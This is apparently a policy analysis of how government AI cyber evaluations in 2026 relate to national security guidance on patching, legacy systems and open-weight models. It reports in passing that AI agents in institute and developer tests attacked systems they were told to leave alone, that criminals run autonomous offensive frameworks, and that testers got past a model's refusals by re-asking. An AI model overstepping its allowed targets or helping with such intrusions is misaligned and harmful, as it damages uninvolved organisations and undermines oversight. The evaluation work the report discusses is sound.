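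Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further, saying that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on "a real network" by itself. The report's summary does not describe that network or its defences, so a security manager cannot judge how closely it resembles their own. Booz Allen also sells cyber services and uses the finding to argue for more American spending on them. Its result deserves less weight than AISI's, which comes with a detailed account of the target and a long list of its faults.

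Estimating the NCSC's "proportion" would take a sample of networks, because a test of a single network, real or simulated, can't show how common vulnerability is. An institute would need to test about 100 networks chosen at random to estimate the vulnerable share to within ten percentage points either way. If it tested 100 with a Cyber Essentials certificate and 100 without, it could also get a rough idea of how much the certificate helps. At $168 a run, model use for all 200 would cost about $34,000, far less than the wages of the people supervising the tests.

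The greater difficulty is finding organisations willing to take part. A hospital has good reason to refuse, because agents in both AISI's and OpenAI's tests have attacked systems they were supposed to leave alone. The companies that did volunteer would probably be better defended than average. Government departments could go first, since they have already let frontier models search their public code. They could start with copies of their networks, so that a mistake by the agent would not interrupt a public service.

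## Whether evaluation findings change what the guidance says

Even a test that predicted real break-ins perfectly would be little use to the pump maker if the NCSC gave the same advice whatever the result. Cyber agencies published enough guidance on frontier AI in 2026 to check whether this happens. The recommended actions hardly differ between guidance that followed an institute's test and guidance that followed attacks or a developer's announcement. Agencies did change how fast they want organisations to act and which old systems they will tolerate, but most of those changes first appeared in guidance that cites no institute.

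### Guidance from April to December 2026

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency was among the first to respond, on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) says frontier models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack on it from months to hours. The agency named no model or source for this claim and had seen no sign of misuse, but it listed six measures for organisations to take immediately. For example, organisations were to disconnect a test or development system from the internet if they could not properly restrict access to it.

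New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) followed on 23 April with *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which it based on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview. The agency suggested questions for senior leaders, such as how their organisation would cope if it had to patch more often, and gave technical staff a list of ordinary controls. On 18 June it published further advice in *Frontier AI* (2026), which refers to "significant industry reporting" and tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in.

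The same month, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint warning. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*. They expected frontier models to exceed what the industry anticipated. The warning came after the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models.

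In July Australia's agency sorted its advice by how soon organisations should act. One unusual immediate step is for boards to accept that a hurried or faulty update will sometimes briefly take down internet-facing services. The British NCSC then published two posts a week apart, one about attacks and one about AISI's test on its Zero Energy range.

| Guidance | Trigger | Evidence cited | Main actions | Deadline |
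|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 15 April | Models' reported skill at finding flaws | Unnamed reports | Patch serious flaws, use multi-factor authentication, disconnect exposed test systems | "Immediate" for six measures |
| New Zealand, 23 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's statements | Question leaders about patching, reduce exposure, segment, monitor | None |
| New Zealand, 18 June | Growing use of AI to find flaws | Industry reporting | Assume compromise, reduce exposure, use AI carefully to find flaws | None |
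| Five Eyes, June | Faster AI progress than expected | The agencies' own forecast | Reduce exposure, patch faster, deal with old systems, control access, rehearse incidents | None, but risks will change within "months" |
| Australia, July | Attacks that AI can prepare within hours | The agency's own assessment | Patch flaws of every severity in exposed services, remove unsupported ones | Four stages without dates, and a daily check of exposed services |
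| UK, 24 November | Attacks since September | Incidents in several sectors | Apply established good practice | None |
| UK, 1 December | AISI's Zero Energy test | AISI's results, including its work on open-weight models | Shrink what faces the internet, remove systems nobody can maintain, strengthen the rest | Patch exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)" |

The April lists from Singapore and New Zealand already contain the five standard controls: reduce internet exposure, patch, segment the network, use multi-factor authentication and monitor for intruders. The later documents repeat most of them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier described the Five Eyes advice as the standard advice everyone gives, "albeit with newfound urgency", in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security).

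### The rise in attacks since September

The NCSC based its 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on real attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself, which security testers originally designed for authorised work. To power them, attackers used cheap open-weight models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers.

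Artex was the framework attracting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups have it. The NCSC named five other frameworks, but expected the particular tools in use to change.

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the frameworks quickly tried one internet-facing service after another. Some attacks knocked services offline, while others gave the attackers a foothold in a network from which an agent or a person could continue.

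The agents exploited no new weaknesses and used tools that any typical attacker could already get. Their advantage was that they worked quickly, searched exhaustively, learned from failed attempts and cost little. An intruder can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC judged that established good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. In the United States, CISA also thinks the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*.

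This is the best public evidence of what attackers currently do with AI, but the increase is described only as "marked", with no figure. As recently as 22 September, Martin reported that suppliers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, so the increase was either very new or hard to see. Some of the increase may also reflect investigators learning to recognise the frameworks.

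The claim about prevention also has a weakness, because the NCSC can only count attacks that somebody noticed. The frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, but quieter attacks may have used methods that basic precautions would not stop. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be designed to be stealthier.

### Patching within hours

Under Cyber Essentials, the pump maker has 14 days to install updates that fix serious vulnerabilities. In December the NCSC wanted updates to internet-facing systems installed within hours. This shorter deadline is the largest change in any of the documents, and it appeared alongside an institute's test result, so it looks like the clearest case of a test changing the advice.

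The test may have persuaded the NCSC to go further, but agencies had been moving in this direction since April. That month, CSA Singapore told organisations to treat serious flaws as urgent incidents because AI could turn newly published ones into attacks within hours. *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, from Britain's NCSC, told organisations to get ready for a surge of updates. CISA's directive in June set a three-day limit for the most dangerous flaws in federal systems.

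Zero Energy also says little about how fast to patch. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to get through a network, but a company deciding how fast to patch needs to know how long an attacker takes to turn a new update into a working attack on machines that lack it. The table below shows how long a company would be exposed if that took two days or six hours. It leaves out flaws that attackers knew about before the update.

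| Company installs the update after | Exposure if the attacker needs 2 days | Exposure if the attacker needs 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 days | 13 days 18 hours |
| 3 days | 1 day | 2 days 18 hours |
| 12 hours | None | 6 hours |

In both cases, cutting the patching time from 14 days to three removes 11 days of exposure, while cutting it from three days to 12 hours removes at most another two and a half. The pump maker's contractor could probably manage three days by changing a work schedule, but patching within hours would require someone on call at weekends. That is worth paying for only if attackers strike almost immediately, as automated frameworks that scan many companies cheaply might well do.

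ExploitBench already measures how far a model gets in turning a patch into an attack, but CAISI's published scores leave out how long it takes. If CAISI or another institute reported the median number of hours to a working attack, cyber agencies could base a patching deadline on that figure.

Agencies also disagree about which flaws need patching quickly. Australia wants organisations to patch flaws of every severity in internet-facing services, because an attacker can combine several minor ones into a serious attack. CISA's directive lets federal agencies postpone lower-risk fixes. A company cannot fully follow both. An institute could build a test network with only minor flaws and measure how often AI models broke in. If they rarely succeeded, the pump maker could safely use CISA's approach and save its contractor much work.

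### Old systems and intruders already inside

In April, CSA Singapore recommended an "assume breach mentality" as one of its longer-term measures. Two months later, NCSC NZ explained the reasoning. Attacks that use zero-day flaws, which the supplier does not yet know about, are hard to prevent or detect, and AI leaves less time to patch the flaws that suppliers do announce. An organisation should therefore expect some attackers to get in, and prepare to notice and contain them. The Five Eyes statement also says that "breaches will occur".

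This advice is older than frontier models. Security architects have long argued that a network should not trust a user or machine merely because it is already inside. Zero Energy is good evidence for this principle, but agencies on three continents had adopted the principle months before AISI published the result.

In December the NCSC applied the idea to internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. The owner should plan to replace or remove such a system and, until then, assume that it "may already be compromised", in the words of KBY Technologies. The pump maker would therefore separate its remote-access device from the rest of the network, search the device's records for signs of intrusion and change the passwords that staff had used on it.

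The Five Eyes agencies had already called unsupported systems "strategic liabilities" in June, and Australia had told organisations to remove them much sooner. AISI's test cannot be the evidence for this change, since Zorz reports that Zero Energy had no legacy systems. The case for removal comes from experience and simple reasoning. A supplier that has stopped issuing updates will not fix the next flaw, and attackers with AI will find that flaw sooner.

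Disconnecting a machine often costs much less than replacing it. Patrick Miller of Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy for industrial companies, argues that owners of industrial equipment often cannot patch it within three days but can control whether it is reachable from the internet. The pump maker's contractor could take the old controller off the internet this week, even if its replacement has to wait for next year's budget.

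### Using AI in defence

The institutes have influenced the advice on defensive AI more than they have influenced any other change in the guidance. AISI and the NCSC published their joint post on the subject before any model had finished The Last Ones. AISI added some practical evidence by searching its own cloud systems, although it ran the search on a copy used for testing.

By June the Five Eyes agencies were telling all defenders to use AI because attackers were already using it. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said models were finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

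Agencies are more cautious about letting AI change a live network. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. He expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Australia accepts automated responses if people have approved them in advance, their scope is narrow and staff can reverse them. NCSC NZ wants organisations to run even a model that only searches for flaws in an isolated environment with minimal permissions, preferably away from live systems. It also points out that using an outside AI service may send a company's source code to the supplier.

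This difference in caution matches the evidence. Government teams have used models to find flaws in real code, while Zero Energy had no AI defender. If AISI added one to its next range, it could count how many intrusions the defender stopped and how many legitimate users it locked out. A company would need both figures to judge whether the defender was worth having, because a system that disconnected everyone would stop every attack.

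### New Zealand's advice without an institute

New Zealand appears to have no AI Safety Institute. It was not a founding member of the institutes' international network in 2024, and its cyber-defence guidance from April and June 2026 does not mention any country's institute. If testing by a national institute greatly improved such guidance, New Zealand's should look noticeably worse than Britain's.

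Evaluation findings do not change what the guidance says. New Zealand's April list of technical controls was more detailed than AISI's four precautions and, unlike them, covered segmentation. Both countries then referred readers to existing standards, New Zealand to its Minimum Cyber Security Standards and Britain to Cyber Essentials. New Zealand's June advice on software suppliers recommends keeping a list of the open-source components in each product, so that staff can tell which products a newly discovered flaw affects.

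New Zealand and the British agency recommended the same actions, but only the British agency set a time limit for patching, estimated which networks were most at risk, and forecast when freely downloadable models would catch up. It did so in December, with access to AISI's findings.

New Zealand also had to rely on a company's description of its own product. NCSC NZ's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* relies on Anthropic for the claim that the model can find unknown flaws and turn them into attacks. NCSC NZ carefully attributed the claim with the words "Anthropic says". By 23 April AISI had published its own evaluation, which could have given New Zealand's readers an independent view of the model and the limits of the evidence.

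Testing could have improved another part of the April guidance. New Zealand told readers that, for frontier models other than Mythos Preview, creating a working attack "is not an automated process". This was soon out of date. Within weeks GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones without human help, and by July CAISI had found that several models could make progress on ExploitBench by themselves. A company that relied on New Zealand's statement would have underestimated how many models could help an attacker.

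New Zealand is an imperfect comparison, though. It shares intelligence with Britain and the United States and signed the Five Eyes statement, so its officials may well have known about unpublished tests. They could also read everything AISI published. New Zealand's example therefore shows that a country can write sound guidance without its own institute, but not that it could do so if no institute existed anywhere.

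Singapore is a useful second case because it has an institute. Its April advisory does not cite that institute or any other, and it reads much like New Zealand's. Both countries published their advice within about two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, when most of the available evidence was the developer's claims. The British post, published in December, could draw on eight more months of tests and attacks. New Zealand's next guidance will be a fairer comparison because the Zero Energy results will be available by then.

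### Old advice and new urgency

The NCSC acknowledged that its December advice was not new, according to KBY Technologies. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, written for customers of a British security company, likewise says that the advice is familiar but the NCSC wants organisations to act on it faster.

Sceptics of testing can point to the advice that came out of AISI's hardest test yet, which was to patch, use stronger logins and keep backups. The NCSC's post a week earlier had recommended similar precautions based on incidents alone, and the pump maker's contractor could have written most of the list in 2020.

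The NCSC's order of priorities is also based less on the test than it appears to be. Its first priority is the internet-facing edge, meaning the machines and services that outsiders can reach. But Zero Energy provides little evidence about attacks on the edge because of the router error. The attacks described in November started there, which is a much better reason for putting it first. If the NCSC had relied on the test alone, it might have put detection inside the network first.

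Supporters of testing can reply that most security standards, besides listing actions, also tell organisations to judge their own risks and spend accordingly. A test can change that judgement while the standard stays the same. Suppose replacing the old controller would cost the pump maker the equivalent of £15,000 a year, and a successful attack on it would cost £500,000. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is £5,000, and keeping the controller is reasonable. At 5%, the expected loss is £25,000, and the company should replace it.

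In its December post, the NCSC warned that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, so organisations may need to look again at risks they had accepted. AISI's test supports that warning. A director who kept the controller in 2024 may have assumed that only a rare specialist would bother to attack it. That assumption is much less safe now that a model can do original security research for a median of $168 a run.

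AISI's test result shows which way the risk has moved, but the director cannot tell from it whether the new figure is 2% or 20%. Nobody has measured that, and the NCSC's estimate is too vague to help, so the company still has to guess.

Agencies can also learn from tests about dangers that have not yet appeared in incidents. In November the NCSC saw attackers exploiting known weaknesses with ordinary tools. A week later AISI described models that devised new techniques. If open-weight models gain that ability during 2027, as the NCSC expects, an agency that relied only on incidents could not change its advice until there were victims. Early warning matters most for slow and expensive work such as replacing machinery.

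The two British posts come closest to a fair comparison of the two kinds of evidence, because the NCSC published both within a week. The first, based on incidents, said that good practice would nearly always be enough. The second, which followed a test, added the deadline in hours and the warning about old risk analyses. But AISI had finished its runs on 13 November, so the NCSC may have known the result when it published the first post and kept the stronger message for the second.

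On balance, testing has added urgency but few new actions, so the supporters and the sceptics are both partly right. But urgency has limited benefit if agencies only ever increase it. Richard Horne wanted "10 times urgency" in April, the Five Eyes leaders spoke of months in June, and the NCSC was asking for patches within hours by December. The contractor had the same number of working hours throughout. Test results would be more useful to the contractor if agencies also used them to say which jobs can wait, as CISA did in its directive.

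AISI's experience has had a more direct effect on advice about the AI agents that organisations run themselves. After AISI reported in August that its own agents had acted against real people and organisations, the NCSC published a post on managing the risks of such agents. The timing does not prove that AISI's report caused the post, but few organisations had comparable experience to draw on. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, draws on AISI's account to advise organisations to restrict their agents' access to the open internet and give staff role-specific training for situations involving agents.

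### From a router error to a specific control

AISI's planned changes to Zero Energy show how a test could make guidance on ordinary networks more specific. Every packet of data on a network carries its sender's address, which the sender can falsify. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy accepted packets with false addresses.

The simple remedy is for the router to drop traffic that arrives from the internet with a source address from inside the company, since that address cannot be genuine. Network engineers have recommended this kind of filtering since at least 2000. In AISI's case, expert review did not catch the error, which is another reason to check that the filtering works.

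A control based on this finding might read: "Block traffic from the internet that carries an internal address. Test this from outside once a year and after every change to the router." The pump maker's contractor or a Cyber Essentials Plus assessor could run the test with free software, and the result would be a clear pass or fail. Australia already advises organisations to verify that their patching, segmentation and other controls work, but leaves them to decide how. None of the three priorities that KBY Technologies reports from the NCSC's December post includes such a check.

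Before adding the control to its guidance, the NCSC would need to know whether the error is common and whether fixing it makes much difference. Its incident staff and the assessors could answer the first question. AISI could help with the second by using the two starting points that Thesis9 lists among its plans for the range. It could run a model from the outside start with the router error and again without it, keeping everything else the same. If the model got in just as often and as quickly once the router was fixed, the check should not rank ahead of patching or multi-factor authentication.

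Tests that start with the attacker already inside the network could inform guidance on how often organisations should check their alerts. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy lasted 5 hours 18 minutes. A company that checked its alerts every eight hours might miss an attack of that length, while one that checked every two hours would have at least two chances to see it. The NCSC could use the run time to recommend an interval, but it would have to be shorter than the run time alone suggests, because alerts may not appear at the start of an attack and staff need time to respond.

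AISI would first have to show that such an attack sets off alerts that a person would recognise. In April it planned to simulate networks with real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, but Zero Energy did not include incident response. With a response team on the range, AISI could vary how often the team checked its alerts and record how many attacks the team stopped. The pump maker could then compare the cost of checking every two hours with that of checking every eight, and decide whether to pay its contractor for the night shift.

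## Whether guidance can keep pace with model releases

AISI could take months to prepare an experiment on how often a company should check its alerts, and attackers may have better models by the time the NCSC turns the result into advice. Eight models with notable hacking ability appeared between April and mid-November 2026, or about one a month: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. No agency could rewrite its guidance that often, and the pump maker's contractor would not have time to read it. But most guidance does not need to change when a new model appears, so keeping pace depends on which parts go out of date and how long agencies have to fix them.

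### How fast the time horizon doubles

The usual evidence for rapid progress is the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at success rates of both 50% and 80%. In February 2026 it calculated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared.

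To get a doubling time, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the best-fitting doubling time. The February curve is fitted to only a few models. When AISI left out each model in turn and recalculated, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The true uncertainty is wider, because this check does not cover errors in the tasks. If the six longest tasks suit AI models unusually well, the latest horizon estimates are too long and the estimated doubling time is too short.

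Other estimates are similar. AISI uses METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, studied hacking tasks with ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

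Lyptus's two figures come from the same study, which shows that the choice of starting date can change the result considerably. That choice may also explain some of AISI's change from eight months to 4.7, though AISI treats it as an acceleration. All three groups use METR's method, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the method is sound.

AISI's February curve soon proved too slow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at AISI's rate, until August 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was already solving all six of the longest tasks every time. Part of the difference is probably because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day.

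### Growth during a drafting cycle

If a document takes T months to write and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(T/d) by the time the document is finished.

| Drafting time | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 18 months | 4.8 | 14 | 23 |

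The choice of doubling time hardly affects estimated growth over a month, but it changes the estimate almost fivefold over 18 months, the time a technical standard might take. Even the narrow range from AISI's check, 4.1 to 5.0 months, gives 12-fold to 21-fold growth over those 18 months.

The calculation holds only if the writers stop looking at new models on the day they start writing. If they revise the section on attackers in the final month, that section is at most a month old when the document comes out, however long the rest took.

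Harm does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose an expert would need two hours to break into the pump maker's network. On a simple success curve of the kind used to calculate horizons, with b equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 15 minutes would succeed 11% of the time, one with a three-hour horizon 60% of the time, and one with a 30-hour horizon 94% of the time. The twelvefold increase from 15 minutes to three hours adds 49 percentage points to the success rate, the tenfold increase to 30 hours adds 34, and any further increase could add at most 6.

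Harm also depends on how many people attack, what they want and whether anyone stops them. The attackers behind the rise that the NCSC reported in November used cheap models and well-known weaknesses. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both are older than the first model to finish The Last Ones. A given level of ability can therefore lead to damage well after models first reach it, and a company that watches only the newest model may miss that damage.

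### From release to advice

The four models that most affected British advice in 2026 had quite different histories:

| Model | Announced or released | AISI's test | Result published | Official advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Before deployment | By 15 April | 15 April |
| GPT-5.5 | April | By early May | By 5 May | None of its own |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | By 13 November | 1 December | 1 December |
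| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 18 November | 10–13 November | 1 December | 1 December |

The dates for GPT-6 Astra refer to the Zero Energy range. There was no separate advice on GPT-5.5, perhaps because the ministers' letter was only weeks old and the model performed much like Mythos Preview. The next major warning, the Five Eyes statement, came on 22 June.

The longest wait, two to three months, was for GPT-6 Astra, probably because the AI Security Institute (AISI) had no suitable test for it. AISI built its harder ranges only after April, and one of them, Zero Energy, took five months to build, so it could not have been ready until about mid-September. Once that range was in place, testing GPT-6.2 Astra took four days.

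Outside testers can fill such a gap. Irregular concluded from its own tests in September that GPT-6 Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets. These results were enough to justify an early warning, but not the NCSC's later estimate of which British networks were most exposed.

At AISI's February rate, the time horizon roughly doubles in the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. Designers who set the difficulty for the best model they have seen will therefore finish a test that is already too easy. They could save time by making one change to an existing range, such as adding a response team. Both Astra models beat Zero Energy on its first use, but designers could still use it to measure how much a new defence slows the models down.

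Standards take much longer. NIST published a concept paper for its Cyber AI Profile in February 2025, held a workshop that April and met contributors over the summer. It released the preliminary draft on 16 December, took comments until 30 January 2026 and was still reviewing them in mid-November, 21 months after the concept paper. No model had completed an expert-level task in AISI's tests when NIST started, but by November two had broken into Zero Energy.

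| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| AISI builds Zero Energy | 5 months |
| AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 days |
| AISI prepares and publishes the results | 18 days |
| NCSC responds | Same day |
| NIST goes from concept paper to preliminary draft | 10 months |
| NIST takes public comments | 45 days |
| NIST reviews the comments | More than 9 months |

The public comment period accounts for less than a tenth of NIST's 21 months, so cutting it would save little time and would lose the advice of people who have to follow the document. The review of comments is a better place to look for time to save.

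The delay has done less damage than readers might expect from the growth table. For an outcome such as managing passwords and accounts, the draft advised following standard practice against AI attacks, and that was still right a year later. The advice on letting defensive systems act at machine speed, which participants discussed in May, is more urgent, and organisations are still waiting for a decision on it.

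### How soon open-weight models catch up

The developer of a closed model can limit what attackers do with it. OpenAI, for instance, has GPT-6 Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Nobody can impose such limits on an open-weight model that criminals run on their own machines. Defenders therefore have time to prepare between the release of a capable closed model and the release of an equally capable open-weight model.

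AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, and calls this lag the "preparation time". AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI reached the newer figure by matching each open-weight model to the closed model it most resembled. On 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the separate tasks.

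V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones, where it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not led the field even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, longer than AISI's headline estimate. AISI considers the evidence from its cyber ranges weaker because it has few of them, but they resemble real intrusions more closely than puzzles do. However, AISI did little to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

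Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, an attempt on a range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A criminal could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would not help against an obstacle that V4-Pro can never pass, but they would help a great deal in searching thousands of companies for an easy target. Safeguards barely hindered the tests, as V4-Pro refused a few tasks and AISI got round the refusals by asking again.

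#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, so defenders had a government test result four days before the weights were due. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can now run the model.

How far Kimi K3 trailed depends on the measure. Its average on the cyber range The Last Ones was close to that of Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of about five months. Kimi K3 also finished the range once, and Moonshot released it 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But it could not match the strongest American models' full takeovers on ExploitBench, so it had not yet caught up on that test.

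According to The Decoder, the evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if given network access. AISI had used almost the same words about Mythos Preview in April. Companies with poor defences therefore had little more than three months after Mythos Preview to prepare for a second model assessed as capable of such attacks.

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the ability of the Astra models during 2027. Adding four to seven months to the release dates gives January to April 2027 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, and mid-March to mid-June for GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC's wording allows for a longer delay, which is sensible because AISI warned that its study could not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that closed models had made since April. The Astra models have since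 made another such jump.

### The time left to an organisation

An organisation cannot use the whole gap, because part of it has gone before the advice appears:

time left = open-weight gap − time from release to advice − time to carry out the advice

For GPT-6 Astra, the advice came about two and a half months after release. In the table, a negative number means the pump maker finishes after an open-weight model has caught up. The first and last job lengths are invented. The middle one is the median time organisations take to fix a flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of an American think tank, reports that this median has risen from 32 days to 43.

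| Job | Time needed | Time left with a 4-month gap | With a 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on multi-factor authentication | 2 weeks | 1 month | 4 months |
| Fix a listed flaw | 43 days | A few days | 3 months |
| Replace the old controller | 9 months | −7½ months | −4½ months |

If the NCSC had published its advice on the day GPT-6 Astra was released, every figure would improve by two and a half months. That would help with work that takes a few months, such as dividing the network into zones. The controller would still be late, because to have a new one running by January 2027, the pump maker would have had to order it in April 2026, about five months before GPT-6 Astra was released.

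The delay before open-weight models match closed ones does not guarantee safety. Attackers can buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, and better software can make up for a weaker model. Aspen Digital describes how the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with older commercial models and a program to coordinate them. However, criminals may take months to start using a new model after its release.

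The gap between models hardly matters for newly announced flaws. Aspen Digital cites a public tracker on which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack is less than a day. An organisation that takes 43 days to fix such a flaw is far too slow, whichever model criminals have.

### Remedies for outdated guidance

Britain already separates guidance that changes slowly from guidance that responds to events. Cyber Essentials has covered the same five areas since 2014, while the NCSC publishes posts as events occur. This works well for the choice of controls, which hardly changed in 2026, but badly for numerical limits set in a document that is rarely revised. The scheme's 14-day limit for patching did not change when the NCSC called for patching within hours in December. The scheme's owners could put the deadline in a short annex and revise it separately. But certificates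 last a year, so a new deadline applied at renewal would reach only about half of the holders in six months.

An agency could also write advice in advance that takes effect when models reach a capability threshold. For example, it could announce now that certified companies will have to patch internet-facing systems within a day once an open-weight model finishes Zero Energy. Companies could then plan and budget for the change, and the agency would not have to draft advice in a hurry.

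CISA's directive on patching sets deadlines partly by whether an attacker can automate the attack. As models improve, more flaws will get the three-day deadline without CISA having to revise the directive. This is the most promising approach for other guidance, because the rules don't need rewriting each time the evidence changes.

A threshold needs a trigger that a small number of runs can detect. An open-weight model that finishes the range 30% of the time has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, but only a 62% chance of finishing three times or more. One success is therefore the better trigger. Ten attempts would still miss a model with a 5% success rate more often than not, and such a model could be dangerous if attempts cost a dollar each.

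Thresholds also fail if institutes have not built the right test, and a threshold may give little warning. Success on Zero Energy rose from no runs to every completed run in one generation of models, so an agency that waited for partial success before telling companies to prepare would have told them too late.

Expiry dates are simpler. An author could choose the factor, g, by which the time horizon can grow before a document needs checking, and set the document's life at d × log₂ g months, where d is the horizon's doubling time in months. If g is four, the document would last 16 months when the horizon doubles every eight months, but just over nine at AISI's February rate. The agency would then have to check it, even if only to confirm that nothing needed to change.

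An expiry date suits a patching deadline or a description of attackers. It would be harmful on advice to use multi-factor authentication, because some readers would take an expired page as permission to stop. It also would not catch statements that become wrong within weeks, such as New Zealand's April statement about automated attacks, because no sensible author would set an expiry date that soon. Agencies can avoid that kind of mistake by naming the models tested and the test date whenever they describe what AI cannot do.

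Testing before release would give organisations more time without any change to the documents. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra about five days before its launch, but the advice came out about two weeks after. Testing and publication took 22 days. With the 30 days of early access that the American executive order allows US agencies, AISI and the NCSC could publish on the day of release with a week to spare. If AISI lost 17 days of that access, as it did in September, it would have only 13 left, fewer than the 22 it needed for Astra.

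Early testing has other limits. The developer may change the model after the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Uncooperative developers will not provide access. Early access is also of little use if the institute still needs five months to build the test.

### Forecasts to 2027 and 2028

None of these remedies would have got the pump maker's controller replaced in time. For work this slow and expensive, organisations need a forecast of new attack capabilities before any model has them.

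The NCSC has published three assessments of how AI affects the cyber threat. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* followed the Bletchley AI summit of November 2023 and looked two years ahead. The next, in May 2025, covered the period to 2027. There, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and that a divide would open between systems that kept pace with the threat and a large number that did not. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if their defences lagged. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" conventionally means a probability of at least 95%, and a "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%.

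The NCSC also warned in 2025 that attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure and that AI would almost certainly shorten this time further. If the tracker cited by Aspen Digital is roughly right, the time has since shortened, as the NCSC predicted. Events in 2026 also fit the predicted divide, as large software suppliers sped up their patching while the typical organisation took longer to fix the flaws on CISA's list.

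These successes deserve only moderate credit, because the predictions gave the direction of change but not its size or date, so nobody could have used them to choose between replacing a controller in 2026 and in 2028. They did give companies a reason to start slow work early. A director who had read them in May 2025 would have had nearly a year's start on one who waited for Mythos Preview.

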